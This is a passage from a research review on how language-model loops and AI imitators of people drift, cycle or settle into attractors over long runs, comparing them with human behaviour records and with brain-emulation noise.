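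The researchers measured this with an edit distance, roughly the share of characters that must change to turn one text into another. Their score is 1 minus the average distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier, so exact alternation scores 1. On English sentences, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. The cycles are therefore only approximate, since versions two rounds apart differed by 14 to 40 per cent on average.

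The task itself encourages the cycle, because each new version has to differ from the current one and keep its meaning, and the previous version already does both. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version, so that the new one had to differ from two texts, the model cycled through three versions. Translating a text back and forth between two languages produced a similar alternation.

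The cycles persisted even when the researchers changed the prompt or the model from round to round. Replacing words with synonyms in 5 per cent of the text lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, though reordering words lowered it to 0.62. But the procedure favoured repetition, because in each round it generated ten candidates and kept the most probable. Picking a candidate at random instead weakened the cycle.

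### Turning a text into a state

Edit distance compares wording, but most of the other studies compare meaning. They use a *sentence encoder*, a neural network that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so researchers can treat each text as a point and follow a run from point to point.

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) uses embeddings to sort loops into three classes. A *contractive* loop converges on one region of the embedding space, an *oscillatory* loop cycles among several, and an *exploratory* loop keeps moving without settling. The experiment used only one small model and one starting sentence.

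In one loop, the model rewrote the sentence 50 times to make it more fluent. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the similarity between successive versions stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, and the similarity to the original settled near 0.75. Tacheny classes this loop as contractive. Wang's paraphrase loops oscillate when measured by wording. But two wordings of the same idea have nearly the same embedding, so a cycle between them can look like convergence to a single point.

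In the other loop, the model summarised the sentence and then negated its main idea. Successive versions had similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.6. Tacheny found no clusters and classed the loop as exploratory. However, the method counts texts as a cluster only if successive ones are similar, so it would also have found none in a loop that alternated between two opposite statements.

An embedding also leaves out much of what determines the next step. The model's real state is all the text in its context window, and Tacheny does not claim that the embedding space is the true state space. "I'll pay you on Monday" and "I'll pay you on Tuesday" have similar embeddings, but the recipient would write a different letter on Tuesday morning depending on which promise was made. A run can therefore return to the same point in embedding space and then continue differently, which an orbit of a deterministic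 rule cannot do.

### Conversations between copies of one model

The best-known pattern appears in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), a report on tests of the two models. Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely to each other in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The copies tended to move from questions about consciousness to gratitude and then to spiritual language, and some conversations ended with little more than symbols. One conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 spiral emojis across all 200.

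Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it emerged "without intentional training". It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests, where the model had a task or a role to play.

The length of the conversations matters. According to system card text reprinted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out*, models that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns. They had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other by then, but had not reached the spiritual stage. Two people with nothing left to say would also stop, so an imitator that has to keep producing text past that point has no example to follow in the records of the person it imitates.

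*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) had already described a conversation in which Claude moved into Buddhist themes, but it attributed the direction to the human partner, who raised the themes and kept asking Claude to go further. When two copies of Claude talk, no person steers them after the opening instruction.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with seven models, each holding five 60-message conversations with a copy of itself. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the spiritual stage within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach it. The pattern therefore appears in models from several companies, but not in every model from the company that first reported it.

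Each copy may be reflecting its partner's positive tone back slightly amplified. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) credit this explanation to the writer Scott Alexander. The tone would then follow the rule x → ax with a above 1. If each message were 5 per cent warmer than the last, the warmth would grow more than fourfold in 30 messages. Nobody has measured such a factor, and it wouldn't explain why the conversations become spiritual and not just friendly.

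### When different models talk to each other

Ko and Geiping studied 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between two copies of the same model and others between different models. To compare debates on different topics, they subtracted the average embedding for each topic, which leaves mostly the differences in how the models argue.

Debates between copies of a model started close together and then moved to regions that differed from model to model. To measure how separate these regions are, Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance from a model's endpoints to those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They interpret any ratio above 1 as separation, and the ratios ranged from 1.50 to 4.08.

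This test is weaker than it looks. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. The score can therefore never be below 1, and two sets with the same centre and spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than 2.

Other results support the claim better. Repeated runs with new random draws ended in similar regions, and the models still differed from each other when neither copy had a side to defend. Their debates also differed in recognisable ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge model rated Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, while the next-highest model scored 0.12. Copies of Nvidia's Nemotron mostly agreed with each other even though they had opposite sides to argue.

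When two different models debated, they ended on average 24 per cent closer together than their separate self-debates had. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved towards its partner, on a scale from 0 (where the model ends when debating a copy of itself) to 1 (where its partner ends when debating a copy of itself). GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67 of the way on average, and Claude Haiku 0.27. Some of this movement may be chance. If a self-debate happened to end in an unusual place, a second run would probably end nearer the model's average, and the measure can count that as movement towards the partner. But Haiku's partners also commented more on the conversation itself, which suggests real influence.

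A model that imitates a person and writes to other models for a month could pick up their habits. People also adapt to each other, so a faithful imitator should change about as much as the person would with the same correspondents.

### How much text it takes to redirect a run

A run can settle down without having an attractor. Suppose an imitated clerk starts with one morning of "oldest first" and one of "newest first", and on every later morning copies the order from a randomly chosen earlier morning. The share of "oldest first" mornings soon stops changing much, but it may settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and it has no tendency to return to that value if someone disturbs it. To show that a run has an attractor, researchers have to disturb it and see whether it returns.

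In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o mini continue its own text for 30 steps and inserted extra text along the way, written to fit what came before. Kaplanski then used an embedding to assign the end of each run to one of several clusters. With about 40 tokens of inserted text, or roughly two sentences, half of the runs ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same prompt.

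Even undisturbed, two runs with the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35 per cent of the time, because the model picks its words partly at random. The two sentences therefore account for only about 15 percentage points, so the loop is harder to redirect than it first appears. The largest effect beyond chance was 32 points, with 400 tokens. The 35 per cent depends on how finely the researcher divides the clusters, and would be zero with a single cluster.

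Lasting changes were rarer and depended on how much of the history the model received. In the main version, it received only the latest 12,000 characters. After a 400-token insertion, 36 per cent of runs left their original cluster and were still outside it at the end. When the model received the whole history, about half did, rising to between 75 and 80 per cent with a 1,500-token insertion.

Some of the apparent stability in the main version therefore comes from forgetting. The inserted text usually left the model's context before the run ended, so the model could no longer respond to it. An imitator with a short memory may recover from a strange letter for the same reason, but it will also forget promises.

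Kaplanski also tested loops in which each output replaces all the earlier text. When the inserted text became the next state, nearly every run ended in a different cluster, but this is mostly equivalent to starting a new run from a different text. When the inserted text was in the model's input for one step but did not become the next state, only 12 to 32 per cent of runs switched clusters.

### Looking for chaos in chains of thought

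A test for chaos has to remove random word choice, which makes runs diverge even without a disturbance. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made a small reasoning model always choose the most probable next word. They then changed the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, by less than any change of words would, and compared the resulting runs.

In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two runs at first produced the same words and differed only in the model's internal numbers, where the difference sometimes shrank. Then one word differed, and the texts quickly diverged. Jaca and colleagues see this sensitivity as a sign of chaos, but they acknowledge that the gap grows in jumps, that exponential curves fit it poorly, and that they cannot reliably estimate a Lyapunov exponent for the whole system.

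Another of their experiments counts against calling this chaos. They limited how many recent words the model could use. At some intermediate limits, the altered prompt passed out of range before any word had changed, and the two runs then stayed identical because the words still in range were the same in both. In a chaotic system, a small difference in the state grows on its own, but here the altered prompt had to stay in range and keep disturbing each step.

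Calling a language model chaotic is also mathematically questionable, because a model that always picks the most probable word and has a finite context window must eventually repeat itself, like a chaotic map on a digital computer. The cycle may be too long to observe, so the model can still be highly sensitive to small changes over practical lengths. Models ordinarily choose words with some randomness, and when Jaca and colleagues added this randomness, it disrupted the fractal-like structure they had found in the model's last layer. Their results support calling the model sensitive to small changes, but don't establish that it is chaotic.

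The word "attractor" is easier to justify, though in a weaker sense than the mathematical one. If sampling gives every word at least a tiny chance, any text in the context window can eventually lead to any other. The model then has a single long-run distribution, whatever the start, and no run stays in one region forever. Researchers use "attractor" to mean a region that many runs enter and few leave within 30 or 60 turns. Even in this weaker sense, the pattern should appear from varied starts and return after the conversation is pushed away from it, and few of these studies test both. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) uses the word differently, for related prompts that become alike as they pass through a model's layers, which involves no rollout.

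### Human retelling also converges

Chains of people also settle into patterns, so settling into one does not by itself make a model unlike people. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied chains in which each person reproduced a story or picture from memory for the next. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) explains that such chains come to reflect what the participants already expect. In a 2008 experiment by Griffiths, Kalish and Lewandowsky, people learned how one quantity depended on another and passed on what they had learned. The chains began with very different relationships, some complicated, but all ended with straight lines, mostly rising ones.

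Under certain assumptions, a chain of participants who each pass on their own version of a message works like Gibbs sampling, a method of drawing from a probability distribution through many small random updates. The starting message gradually loses its influence, and later messages reflect what the participants find most natural. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) applied this design to language models, with each copy rewriting a text and passing it on.

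A faithful imitator should converge to the same place as the person. One-step tests can easily miss a difference in where the two converge. Suppose that each time a person retells a price from memory, the price moves a fifth of the way towards 50, while the imitator's version moves a fifth of the way towards 55. If both start from the same price, their versions differ by only 1 after one retelling, but by 5 after many. This is the error sum ε/(1 − a) with ε = 1 and a = 0.8. If each retelling moved the price only a hundredth of the way, the versions would differ by just 0.05 after one retelling, and the long-run difference would still be 5.

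### Whether training added the attractors

The subjects of these conversations, such as mysticism and consciousness, are common in human writing. But they vary a great deal between models that presumably learned from much of the same writing. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests in a 2026 Anthropic system card, compares 200 self-conversations for each of several Claude models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72 per cent of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35 per cent). Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether the models were merely performing (about 46 per cent). Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly talked about the conversation itself, as it did in Ko and Geiping's debates.

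These differences suggest that each model's training strongly affects which attractor its conversations reach, though Anthropic's training texts may also have changed between models. The paraphrase cycles seem less specific to one model, since they continued when Wang and colleagues switched models between rounds. They could come from human text, similar training methods or the task.

A clearer test would compare a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, with the assistant that further training makes from it. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 70B, using a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The base model's answers were within the human range on three of the four scales and just below it on "enticing". The assistant scored significantly lower on "good", "safe" and "alive". The researchers tested only one pair of models this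 way, and they did not test the base model in long conversations.

Six assistants answered the same questionnaire again after they talked with copies of themselves, and their average scores moved closer to the human range. So a model can end a long run writing text that few people would write, yet match people better on a survey. A survey given at the end of the run may miss a large departure from the person.

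### Drift away from the assistant character

Developers train most of these models to play one character, a helpful assistant, and long conversations can weaken that character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures this by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters, then tracking the model's position along it during a conversation.

In one test, GPT-5 played the user and Qwen 3 32B played the assistant in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each type of subject. The assistant drifted only slightly from its character in conversations about coding or writing. It drifted much further, without the user having to try to break the character, when the user was working through emotional problems or when they discussed whether AI systems are self-aware.

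The subject of the conversation therefore affects how far the model drifts. A model imitating a person for a month might drift little during long stretches of budgets and routine letters, then drift a lot during one painful exchange with a friend, and the average drift over the month would not show the difference.

The axis also measures only distance from the assistant, so it cannot show whether a model is getting closer to any particular person. A model that plays a named person has to leave the assistant character from the start, and it can then drift back towards the assistant or on to a third character that resembles neither. Telling these apart requires comparing the model's behaviour with the real person's.

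## Simulating people's behaviour over days and months

Several research groups have compared the output of language models with records of what people did, ranging from a hundred choices in a laboratory to three months on a video app. Some studies test only single steps, giving the model the person's real history before each prediction, while others use rollouts.

### Predicting choices and making them

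Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, reads the instructions and a person's choices so far and predicts the next choice. For people outside the training data, the typical probability it assigned to their actual choice was about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training and 57 per cent for specialised psychological models.

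*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can do well on this one-step test and still behave unlike a person. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for 50 rounds, and then the other one does. A person plays the first machine until round 55, notices the change, and plays the second from then on. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, because it is shown the person's actual choice after each round. When the model makes its own choices, starting with the first machine, it plays that machine for all 100 rounds.

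Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a task like this one. It predicted choices better than plain Llama did, but when it continued from its own choices, it switched machines less reliably. In some runs it never left the first machine, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The comparison data for this task came from a simple learning model, so the result does not directly measure how far Centaur departs from human behaviour.

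Two other tasks used human data. In one, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have only one, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur did not reproduce this effect in its own runs, although the task was in its training data. In the other, a card-sorting test that was not in the training data, Centaur stuck to outdated rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people did.

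Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people in the first of these tasks. They compared summary measures of exploration estimated from whole runs, while Namazova and colleagues compared how often the model and people chose the better option at each point in a run. A model can match people on the first measure and still differ from them on the second.

Researchers still use Centaur in place of human participants. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used it to simulate 25 participants in each of a series of experiments, with each participant making about 96 choices. It reports that theories built from such data can carry over to people. The theories had to predict how often participants chose each option in a pair, regardless of the order of the choices. An imitator could do well at that without adjusting its choices when a machine stopped paying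 out. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes Centaur's output as often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, but still calls for continual checks against new human data.

### Five people's working days

The office recordings by Cheng and colleagues allow a comparison of real and simulated behaviour over whole days. Five of the people they filmed were there for about four days each, roughly seven hours a day. The researchers built a simulated copy of the office and ran five language-model agents in it, one for each person, through eight-hour days. Each agent chose an activity, carried it out, stored it in memory and chose the next.

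They tried six ways of making an agent resemble its person. One gave it only a name and pronouns. Three others added, respectively, a description written by the person, a description inferred from the recordings, and two recorded days as examples. The *statistical* version chose activities without the language model, using counts of what the person usually did next and at that time of day. It also drew durations from the recordings. The *hybrid* version combined these counts with the language model's suggestions.

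The table shows averages over three language models. The first two columns use the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises as they overlap less. The last column uses the same measure to show how much pairs of days from one person differ.

| Version | Gap in time spent on each activity | Gap in what follows each activity | Changes of activity per day, compared with real days | Difference between one person's days |
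|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and pronouns | 0.21 | 0.36 | 13 fewer | 0.058 |
| Own description | 0.24 | 0.35 | 11 fewer | 0.043 |
| Inferred description | 0.19 | 0.31 | 15 fewer | 0.064 |
| Two example days | 0.22 | 0.33 | 13 fewer | 0.044 |
| Statistical | 0.010 | 0.107 | 38 more | 0.018 |
| Hybrid | 0.010 | 0.091 | 32 more | 0.026 |
| Real people | – | – | 27 in total | 0.097 |

The statistical version matched the overall share of time spent on each activity almost exactly, but its simulated people changed activity about every seven minutes, while real people did so about every 15 minutes. The simulated days were also far too alike.

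Drawing from averages probably explains the sameness. Suppose someone spends every Monday in conversation and every Tuesday at the computer. A simulator that picks each activity according to the person's overall share of time on it will fill both days with an even mix of the two. The long-run shares will be exact, but neither simulated day will resemble any day the person has had.

The descriptions helped surprisingly little. Agents given a description written by the person they imitated were no closer to that person's use of time than agents given only a name and pronouns. The inferred descriptions did slightly better, but this advantage disappeared on days left out of the inference. The statistical versions kept most of their advantage on those days, with a gap of about 0.07 in time spent, compared with about 0.29 for the others.

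The results come from only five people in one office over one week, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings, but the pattern held for all three language models.

### Three months on a video app

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, used much longer records. They collected everything that 200 users did on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou over three months, which came to 2.12 million interactions with videos, live streams, advertisements, shopping and searches. The researchers gave language models a user's real history and asked them to predict what the user did next, such as whether they liked a video, how long they watched it or what they wrote to customer service.

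The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.6 out of 100. Three human annotators with the same information scored 56.1 on a sample of the tasks. The annotators did not know the users, so their score does not measure how well the users could have predicted their own behaviour.

A user's own history was essential. Given a case where the user acted and a case where they did not, one model with this history ranked the first higher 67 per cent of the time. With no history, or with another user's, it did little better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. But giving models four or eight times as much history did not consistently help.

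The models also erred in consistent directions. Real users took a positive action, such as liking a video, in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and models overestimated engagement by 40 to 60 per cent. In customer service conversations, the models were polite where real customers were often angry. They also made users too similar to one another. For real users, the variation in one user's behaviour over time was about 0.29 times the difference between users. For simulated users the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87, so the difference between users was only slightly larger than the variation in one user's behaviour over time.

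Chen and colleagues never let the models continue from their own predictions, so these are all one-step errors. In a rollout, such errors might grow. Suppose a person likes 8 per cent of videos, and an imitator likes each video with a probability of 0.08 plus half the share of likes in its recent history. Given the person's real history, the imitator likes 12 per cent. Once its own likes fill the history, the share settles at 16 per cent, because 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.16. The excess has doubled from 4 percentage points to 8, which matches the error sum ε/(1 − a) for ε = 4 percentage points and a = 0.5.

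### Repetition and drift over eight weeks

Gong and colleagues ran the longest rollouts. Their system, E²Sim, simulated ten people in four connected settings, with six actions a day for 60 days. It keeps a separate record of each person's goals, plans and knowledge, and updates it after every action. For comparison, the researchers asked the same language model to write the days directly, in four ways.

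In each of the first eight weeks, about 1 to 3 per cent of actions in E²Sim exactly repeated earlier ones. In most of the directly written versions, the share rose to roughly 35 to 60 per cent in the later weeks. These runs were settling into a routine, much as free conversations between models settle into attractors.

However, E²Sim and the other methods had similar rates of *unsupported drift*, a marked change in someone's habits, goals or interests that nothing in the story explains. In the simplest directly written version, a judge model found such a change in about 62 per cent of the cases where the person should have stayed the same. So a system can keep a simulated life from becoming repetitive and still let the person change without explanation.

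The researchers then continued E²Sim's run for 14 more days with parts of the system switched off. One part has the model write several possible outcomes for each action, good and bad, and picks one at random. Without it, exact repetition rose from 2 to 8 per cent, and far more actions went as planned because the model tends to write happy outcomes. Without the part that creates new goals, people had no active project in 30 per cent of time slots by the second week, against 1 per cent in the full system. The consistency score still rose from 53.6 to 58.5, because a judge can find few inconsistencies in a person who does little.

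Gong and colleagues ran each method once and used the same language model to write the simulated lives and to judge them. They had no records of real lives for comparison, so we do not know whether an exact-repeat rate of 1 to 3 per cent is realistic. People can eat the same breakfast for years, and how often their actions count as exact repeats depends on how much detail the record contains.

### Profiles that fade while the model still reports them

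Simulated people usually start from a written profile, which can lose its influence within a single conversation. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told five language models to play students with different levels of ADHD symptoms. Each student talked with a friend about the school day for nine turns. After every third turn, the model filled in a questionnaire about its own symptoms, and three other models, which were not shown the profile, rated the symptoms visible in the latest three turns. Both scales ran from 0 to 36. The model answered the questionnaire in a separate copy of the conversation, so the questions could not reinforce its role in the main one.

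For students with strong symptoms, the self-reports changed by only 0.1 points over the conversation, while the observers' ratings fell by 4.0. For students with moderate symptoms, the observers' ratings fell by 2.8. A model's self-reports are therefore a poor test of whether it is still playing its part.

Self-reports did not match behaviour well even at the start. In single responses, models told only "You are a student" gave themselves an average of 18 points, but observers gave them 4.

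The researchers also ran conversations with scripted questions about lectures, group work and homework, in that order. The observers' ratings of the students with strong symptoms then fell by only 0.1 points, a decline 97 per cent smaller than in the free conversations. But these are exactly the situations in which the symptoms show. As Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge, the profile may not have faded in the free conversations. The talk may have moved on to subjects that gave the student less chance to show it. A real student's symptoms would also be less visible in a chat about the weekend, and the study had no real students for comparison.

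*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews other evidence that instructions weaken, from experiments in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is that the instruction stays the same length while the conversation grows, so it has less and less influence on what the model writes next. Models also tend to agree with their partners and to return to their default manner, and both tendencies would make an awkward or disagreeable character less so over time.

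Reminders may help a model stay in character. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied 23 models in long coding sessions, where many drifted from their usual assistant character. A single exchange of about 78 word pieces moved all of them back towards it, but compressing the history did not reliably do so.

A reminder works less well for an imitated person, because it pulls the imitator back to a fixed description. If the person would have changed their mind on day twelve, an imitator that returns to the day-one profile every morning misses that change. The profile would have to change as the person does, and the updates could then introduce drift.

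### Planning a short stretch at a time

Another way to limit drift is to make fewer decisions about who the simulated person is. In *To Align Long, Plan Short*, Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated students in a physics game about tug-of-war and in a pharmacy simulation where students question a customer. They first sorted real students into profiles by behaviour, such as how much the students tested their ideas.

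In this method, one model reads the profile and plans the next stretch of the session. A second model, which is given the plan but not the profile, chooses the individual actions. The first model then uses a summary of what actually happened to make the next plan. A session may have more than a hundred actions but only a handful of plans. The second model receives the current state before each action, unlike a robot carrying out an action chunk.

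The researchers compared this with a model that referred back to the profile at every action. They scored the simulations in three ways, using recordings of real students kept out of training. *Density* reflects how often a simulated session falls close to real ones. *Coverage* is the share of real sessions that have a simulated one nearby. The *pass rate* is the share of simulated sessions that a judge model and a set of fixed checks accept as realistic and true to their profile. The researchers set the checks so that every real student passed.

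| Model and setting | Density, action by action → with plans | Coverage | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B with examples, pharmacy | 23% → 76% | 2% → 10% | 40% → 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with examples, physics game | 49% → 84% | 49% → 35% | 21% → 70% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on real students, pharmacy | 38% → 65% | 43% → 51% | 53% → 73% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on real students, physics game | 29% → 46% | 11% → 48% | 19% → 48% |

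With plans, GPT-OSS's sessions fit their profiles better as they went on, while without plans the fit stopped improving or declined towards chance. But the smaller model, when given only examples, did worse with plans on some measures, perhaps because the examples made its instructions too long.

The first row also shows that a test of realism can be misleading. Nearly all the simulated pharmacy students passed as real, but they resembled only a tenth of the real students. Training on real sessions raised that share to about half. A set of believable imitators may leave out most of the people it should represent, perhaps including the one a user wants to imitate.

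### What the records leave out

Records leave out the moods, aims and memories behind a person's actions. Because of this *hidden-state problem*, a system that starts out imitating one person can end up imitating another.

Suppose half the staff of a company have privately decided to leave. They turn down 90 per cent of new projects, while the staff who are staying turn down 10 per cent. An imitator trained on everyone's answers turns down its first project with a probability of 0.5. If it refuses, its history now looks like that of someone who is leaving, and it refuses the next project with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Over many runs, the imitator produces the right mix of leavers and stayers, so it has statistical fidelity to the staff as a whole. But if it is meant to imitate one particular person who is staying, half of its runs will start with a refusal, and in most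 of those it will go on behaving like someone who is leaving.

A longer record can reveal some of the hidden state. Chen and colleagues traced 180 purchases and similar decisions back through users' histories. More than 60 per cent depended on something that happened more than three days earlier, and about 82 per cent involved more than one part of the app. A record of one shopping session would have left out those causes.

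Cheng and colleagues suggest combining activity records with interviews, or with asking people at intervals during the day what they intend to do. They warn that a simulator that reproduces people's behaviour but not their reasons for it may fail when conditions change. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that, in the survey study described earlier, simulations based on two-hour interviews matched people's answers about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own when asked again. Simulations based only on facts such as age and sex reached about 70 per cent. But a questionnaire does not test how a simulated person would behave over a month.

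Another approach is to have the model estimate the hidden state. *ShopMind* (2026) models the beliefs and intentions of online shoppers and predicts what would follow from each possible action before choosing one. Looking two steps ahead improved its match with real shoppers, but looking further made several scores slightly worse, which the paper attributes to errors building up in the predicted steps.

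The problem is more serious when the hidden information concerns the world, because an imitator can then treat its own guesses as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this *delusion*. Suppose half of all suppliers are honest, and a person who has met them can tell which. The person pays honest suppliers in advance 95 per cent of the time and dishonest ones 5 per cent of the time. An imitator that cannot tell them apart pays a new supplier in advance with a probability of 0.5. Because an advance payment was strong evidence of honesty in the records of the person's behaviour, the imitator then acts as if the supplier were honest and pays in advance again with a probability of about 0.9. But it made the first payment without any information about the supplier's honesty, so half of its first advance payments go to dishonest suppliers, compared with one in twenty advance payments in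 the records.

The imitator should learn about the supplier only from what the supplier does, such as whether the goods arrive, and never from its own payments. For example, it can guess whether the supplier is honest, act as the person would if the guess were right, and revise the guess when deliveries arrive or fail to. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) explains that little goes wrong with ordinary imitation when the world's reactions soon reveal the hidden fact, but that the delusion is large when most of the evidence in the records comes from the expert's own decisions. Someone who acts confidently on private knowledge is therefore especially hard to imitate from records.

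### How much people differ from themselves

How much a person's own inconsistency matters depends on which of the four standards of fidelity a study measures.

| Study | Compared with | Did the model continue from its own output? | What the study measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binz and colleagues | Participants left out of training | In a few tasks | Mostly one-step error, with some statistical fidelity |
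| Namazova and colleagues | Participants in two tasks, a learning model in the third | Yes | Statistical fidelity |
| Cheng and colleagues | The same five people | Yes | Statistical fidelity to each person |
| Chen and colleagues | The same 200 users | No | One-step error |
| Gong and colleagues | Nobody | Yes | Coherence, which any possible path must have |
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | A written profile | Yes | Whether the profile stays visible |
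| Radmehr and colleagues | Students left out of training | Yes | Statistical fidelity to a group and, roughly, whether each run is a possible path |

None of them tests path fidelity over a long run, or whether the imitator would get the same results from a month's work.

Scoring an imitator against the person's own consistency, as the 85 per cent figure does, favours imitators that vary too little. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 80 per cent of the time. If asked twice, they give the same answer with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. A faithful imitator, which also says yes 80 per cent of the time, matches them at the same rate. An imitator that always says yes matches them 80 per cent of the time, so it scores higher than both the faithful imitator and the person's own repeated answers.

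The office study shows the same effect with real data. On days left out of the statistics, the simulated days of the statistical and hybrid versions differed from the real day by 0.071 and 0.075 in how the time was spent, while two real days of the same person differed by 0.097 on average. The simulated days were closer to the real day than another of the person's days typically would be, because they were closer to the person's average. An imitator that varied as much as the person would have scored about 0.097 and looked worse. A fair test therefore has to check that the imitator's days differ from the person's days by about as much as the person's days differ from each other, and that the imitator's own days differ from each other by the same amount.

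On other measures, the simulators were well outside the person's own range. The average of a person's other days predicted the number of activity changes on the missing day to within about 6, while the simulators were off by 17 to 33.

The difference between a person's days, 0.097, is a reasonable baseline for an imitator that knows nothing about the day ahead. Some of that difference comes from meetings, visitors and deadlines, which would be the same if the person lived that day again. An imitator that has the person's calendar and incoming letters should therefore come closer than 0.097, but nobody can rerun a person's day to measure how much closer.

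## Brain emulation and the sensitivity of brains to small errors

An imitator trained on records of behaviour has to guess at the moods, aims and memories behind that behaviour. Whole brain emulation would instead copy the brain that produces it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes a plan to scan one person's brain in fine detail, build a software model of its parts and connections, and run the model on a computer.

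The copy would still contain errors from the scan and from the model of each cell. How long it stayed faithful would depend on whether brains amplify or dampen small errors, which varies with scale.

### Single neurons

Neurons signal to each other with *spikes*, brief electrical pulses that either happen in full or not at all. In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) injected the same current about 25 times into a neuron in a slice of rat cortex, with drugs blocking signals from other cells. With a constant current, the time of the first spike varied by only 0.6 milliseconds, but after 0.9 seconds that of the last spike varied by 31 milliseconds. With a current that fluctuated as natural input does, nearly every spike recurred within about a millisecond of the same time throughout the trial.

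Under a constant current, each spike's timing depends on when the previous one occurred, so timing errors add up. A sudden rise in a fluctuating current triggers a spike when the rise occurs, which largely cancels the earlier errors. This correction sometimes failed, and one missing or extra spike then disturbed several later ones.

Other experiments found limits to this reliability. *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points of Membrane Potential Dynamics* (2012) reports that spike times hardly changed over a wide range of input strengths, but at certain strengths a small change in the input shifted them a lot. Russo, Stanley and Najafi (2025) compared 1,851 mouse and human neurons in *Spike reliability is cell type specific and shapes excitation and inhibition*. They found that reliability depended on cell type and that human neurons were less reliable than mouse neurons.

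Some single neurons are chaotic. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review of the evidence, gives the example of a lobster neuron that can switch between regular and chaotic firing. Connecting neurons can create chaos or remove it, so we cannot predict how a network will behave from tests on isolated cells.

### One extra spike in a network

In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues recorded from the cortex of living rats. They estimate that one extra spike in a neuron causes about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, the third round would add about 22,000 spikes. Total activity can't keep growing like that without causing a seizure, so other spikes must drop out to compensate. The total then stays normal, but the extra spike changes which neurons fire and when.

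Measuring how far the pattern changes requires running the same brain twice from the same state, which is possible only in a simulation. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues did this in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), using a detailed model of 31,346 neurons from rat cortex. The model includes the randomness of synapses, the junctions between neurons, which often fail to pass on a spike. Within 20 milliseconds, two runs that started from an identical state but used different random draws were more than half as different as unrelated runs.

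Nolte and colleagues then fixed all the random draws and added a single spike. The runs diverged more slowly, but ended up about as far apart. When they cut the feedback between neurons, by replaying recorded spikes into each cell, an extra spike had only a small, brief effect. So the network amplifies errors in this model. Izhikevich (2009), in *Large scale model of the human brain*, found the same sensitivity in a noiseless model with a million neurons, where changing one spike reorganised all the firing within half a second.

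An emulation of such a network would lose path fidelity almost immediately, but its statistics might still match the original's. In the model by Nolte and colleagues, most neurons' spike counts over one second varied much less between runs than they would have if firing were purely random.

Experiments on living animals seem at first to show more stability. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, used light to trigger a few spikes in single neurons of awake mice. About 15 per cent of the recorded neighbours fired more within 132 milliseconds. A program could often identify the stimulated neuron from its neighbours' activity, but only while the stimulation lasted.

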